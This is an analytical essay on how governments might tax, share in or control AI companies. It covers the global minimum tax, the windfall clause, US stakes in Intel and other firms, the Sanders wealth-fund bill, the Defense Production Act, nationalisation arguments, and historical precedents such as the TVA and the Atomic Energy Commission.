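In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary makes a profit of $500 million in a country that taxes profits at 10%, it pays $50 million there. Another country, usually the company's home state, can collect the missing 5%, or $25 million. The company pays 15% either way, so the low rate does little to attract it.

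The agreement exempts some profit based on a company's payroll and physical assets. From 2033 the exemption for assets will be 5% of their value, so a data centre with $10 billion of buildings and equipment could earn $500 million without owing any extra tax. Countries can therefore still use low tax rates to compete for data centres, and they can also offer subsidies.

The agreement is also weak against American companies. President Trump rejected it in January 2025, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the cross-border top-up taxes. A country can still tax the profits they earn on its territory at 15%, but it can't use these rules to tax profits they book in a tax haven. Governments have agreed on a floor, as Dafoe hoped they might, but it doesn't fully bind the companies that lead in AI.

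### The windfall clause

Tax revenue also stays in the country that collects it, while AI may put people out of work everywhere. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract that could send money abroad. An AI company would promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. Dafoe and Jade Leung worked on the proposal.

The illustrative schedule resembles an income tax, with brackets based on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

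| Part of the company's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion and one company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion and 20% of the last $1 trillion:

$0 + $9 billion + $200 billion = $209 billion

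That is about 10% of its profit. A company with $200 billion in profit would owe only $1 billion, so the clause raises very little until a company earns far more than the largest firms do today.

Companies might sign because a windfall seems unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. If the chance were 20%, the cost would be about $13 billion. Companies therefore become harder to persuade as large profits become more likely, and investors who valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion in November 2026 presumably expect very large profits.

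O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but their clause needs only a company's consent, whereas a tax needs a political majority. They also worry that companies would evade the clause through loopholes or accounting, and they leave open who would distribute the money. If a private foundation did, voters could not dismiss its trustees.

### Washington as a shareholder

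The American government has recently become a shareholder on a large scale. In August 2025 it agreed to convert $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid support for the chip maker Intel into a 9.9% stake in the company. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the shares were worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. The paper gain of $32 billion is about $95 per American.

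By then the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, worth around $30 billion. It also has a golden share in US Steel. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop work at a mill in Granite City, Illinois, after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto attached to that share. The government had justified the share on national security grounds, but here it protected local jobs.

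The US government can also take income from companies without owning shares in them. Under a January 2026 rule, it collects part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

A government's influence can go well beyond its formal rights. Days before the Intel deal, Trump had called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested the stake to Tan and that Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

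The clearest example is Nvidia, in which the government owned no stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November 2026 amid questions about national security. According to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Trump reportedly joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for Huang's return. The directors reinstated Huang on 23 November and said that senior officials' input had convinced them he posed no security risk. *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an expert who calls the administration's approach "chaotic state capitalism".

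The US government decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips and can investigate the company, which probably gives it more influence than a 10% stake would. Trump has since said it is "probably not too late" to take a stake as well. By early December he hadn't proposed one to Nvidia, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the company has no comparable grants to convert into shares.

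### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies, with the public becoming "a partner". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that officials had been talking to Sam Altman for over a year about a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to a fund for Americans. The stake reported in July was 5% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*), and Altman suggested that other leading developers should give a similar share.

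Officials disagreed about the plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares towards "Trump Accounts" (investment accounts for children). In September the Pentagon's Emil Michael said he hoped the government wouldn't take stakes in AI companies at all, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The talks had produced no publicly announced deal by early December.

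Senator Bernie Sanders wants public shareholdings in AI companies to carry voting rights as well as provide income. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres and robotics, and those with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

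A commission of seven would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in America more than $1,000:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion a year

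Developers that still spend more than they earn can't pay $350 billion in dividends, though. If the fund raised the money for the public's cheques by selling 5% of its shares each year, its 50% holding would shrink to about 30% after ten years (50% × 0.95¹⁰), and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares sold.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that developers built AI from the "collective knowledge of humanity", mostly without permission or payment. If that creates a debt, the companies owe it to writers in Nigeria and Brazil too, but his fund would pay only Americans. The bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

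The companies' own proposals give away less control. In April, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and pay the returns to the public. Anthropic, which had called for national wealth funds with stakes in AI, said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if shareholders agreed. At the company's November value, those shares would be worth almost $100 billion. But according to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, the fund would be a limited-liability company within Anthropic, with fewer duties to disclose or spend its money than a charitable foundation. The researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic was seeking public favour while keeping control.

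Donated shares cost taxpayers nothing at the start, but a government that buys shares in a struggling developer may be rescuing that company's investors. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the United States has already begun a bailout through direct investments, tax subsidies and help with exports.

### Regulating a company the state partly owns

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that owns shares in AI companies to a referee who has a stake in the teams. The government buys from these companies, investigates them and can sue them, and each decision would affect the value of its shares.

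A government that owns a tenth of Intel has a reason to want customers to buy from Intel rather than its competitor AMD. A profit tax also gives the government an interest in companies' success, but it applies to all of them, so the Treasury has little reason to care which one customers choose. Sanders's fund would largely avoid favouritism by owning half of every large AI company, but it would profit if they all charged higher prices, so its managers might want less competition among them.

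Voters would have a conflict of interest too. Suppose a safety rule delayed new models and cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and at the same payout rate each American would receive about $100 less a year. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth that much, but the smaller payment would give voters a reason to oppose the rule.

This may be why some executives favour public stakes. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think companies expect to gain more from favourable policies than they lose by giving up shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), they would rather tax the industry's energy use and have governments develop public AI. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that a government with a large stake might dictate what an AI system may output.

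Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public ownership as a way to give people a say in how AI companies change their work and public debate. They criticise the Intel deal for its lack of public debate, and point out that European governments own parts of companies such as Renault and Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes at Volkswagen, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on the supervisory board. That has helped to protect jobs at the company's factories, but it didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating in diesel emissions tests, so a government with votes on a company's board still needs inspectors.

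Officials may also have a personal interest. Trump owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to his financial disclosures. The White House told CBS News that outside institutions manage his investments independently and denied that the effort to reinstate Huang was a conflict of interest.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Emergency powers can give a government some control over a company in which it owns no shares. The US Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them before other orders. The company keeps its owners and managers, and the government pays for what it orders. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025.

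When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, it was unclear how far this power went. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that this depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. An order to supply the government with an existing model before other customers resembles an order for steel. An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks would force the company to make a product it has never sold, which is harder to justify under a law about prioritising orders.

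The Act is a weak basis for seizing a whole company. It originally let the president requisition some property for compensation, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, without relying on the Act. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority.

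### The argument over nationalisation

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over the AI companies without compensating their owners. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that it kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He argues that the public can't see inside the laboratories, so it can't tell whether they are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he says that only the state has enough power to match the companies.

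If the danger is as great as some developers say, it seems strange to leave their shareholders in control of it. A single public owner could also stop American laboratories from racing one another. But if the warnings are mostly fraud, that is a reason to prosecute those responsible rather than to buy a worthless company. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic for allowing a model to kill up to 50 people. This is a misreading, because the figure is a threshold for special rules on catastrophes, and the ordinary law on deaths and injuries would still apply below it.

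A more serious problem with Ackerman's method is that the Defense Production Act, which he calls "the lever of victory", doesn't authorise confiscation. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Buying Anthropic at November's share price would cost roughly a quarter of annual federal spending, and the money would go to the investors he wants to leave with nothing.

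Some executives may welcome a state takeover. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, claims that AI companies have begun to talk about government intervention because they want to shift their legal liabilities, for example over copyright. Karp is accusing other companies, and the article gives no direct evidence of their motives.

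Adam Thierer argues against nationalisation in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as shares and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which many companies try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. In his view, officials who owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and would probably protect their past choices. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

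This is a strong argument against merging the leading laboratories into one agency, because nobody knows which methods will produce safe or useful AI. It is a much weaker argument against a passive stake, which needn't involve officials in technical decisions. Thierer could answer that the Nvidia case shows how easily a government can influence a company without formal rights, though that influence didn't come from ownership.

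In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) proposed a middle course in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, with the government taking over the two developers if investors lose faith in them. The government would then pay much less and could direct the models towards public purposes. Anthropic's successful share offering makes such a takeover unlikely for now, while OpenAI has postponed its own until 2027.

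### Electricity and the atom

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Kim discusses in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, is one of two American precedents that supporters of public control often look to. During the First World War the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make ingredients for explosives. In 1921 the car maker Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and in 1933 it created the Authority, a public corporation that still sells electricity across the region.

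The Tennessee Valley Authority is a better precedent for public computing than for nationalising an AI company, because the government already owned the dam at Muscle Shoals. Electricity is also the same whoever sells it, so customers could easily compare public and private prices. A dam can work for a century, whereas an AI chip is out of date within a few years. The Authority's recent history also shows that political intervention can threaten a public body's independence. In 2025 Trump dismissed several of its directors, temporarily leaving the board without enough members to take major decisions.

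The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the United States' fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Even under this state monopoly, private contractors still ran many of the plants day to day.

Atomic energy resembles frontier AI in its danger and military value, but the government had built the atomic industry itself and had few private owners to compensate. It could also guard and count nuclear material, whereas a model's weights can be copied without removing the original, and people around the world have already downloaded open models. Frontier models also have around a billion ordinary users, while the public did not use reactors in 1946.

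The monopoly had mixed results. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 anyway. Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first American bombs, lost access to the research and developed its own bomb. From 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence, and in 1974 it abolished the commission, largely because the same body was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The regulator that replaced it has no duty to promote the industry.

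### Keeping ownership apart from force

A conflict of interest weakens a regulator, whereas full nationalisation risks making the state too powerful, because it would add the most capable AI to the force a president already commands. Suppliers could no longer refuse the president's demands, as Anthropic refused Hegseth's. If the government merged the laboratories, there would also be no competitor to compare them with. Staff could still object, but secrecy laws might stop them from warning the public.

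The civilian commission at first kept custody of the atomic bombs, and the armed forces took over most of them only during the 1950s. A public AI laboratory could similarly answer to a civilian board, and a law could limit what soldiers and police do with its models. The board would offer little protection if the president could dismiss its members at will, so judges and legislators would also need access to records of how the government used the models.

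Norway's oil fund avoids most of the conflict of interest that arises when a state owns shares in companies it regulates, because it invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a listed company's votes. An American AI fund couldn't invest only abroad, since the leading AI companies are American. Holding non-voting shares through a body separate from the regulators would come closer to Norway's solution. Other countries can follow Norway and buy shares in listed AI companies, which gives them some of the profits without Washington's permission.

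Congress could also give the US government's shareholdings in companies a firmer legal basis. It authorised the bank rescues of 2008, but the Trump administration made its investments without such approval, DeHaven told CBS News. Democrats have complained that nothing prevents the holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. A statute could require the government to publish the terms of its investments and bar officials who oversee a company from owning its shares.

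Golden shares need limits, since a government can threaten a veto to get something unrelated. In 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because it gave officials too much discretion. The court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies, which covered specific decisions, set strict deadlines for objections and allowed appeals to a judge. A golden share in an AI developer could meet the same standards if it covered only specific decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test or selling the company to a foreign buyer.

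Emergency control should have a deadline. The American government took over the railways in December 1917, and Congress soon passed a law that set the owners' compensation and required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners got them back in March 1920. An AI company would be harder to return, because officials could keep copies of its models. An emergency law would therefore also have to specify who must delete the copies and who may check that they have been deleted.
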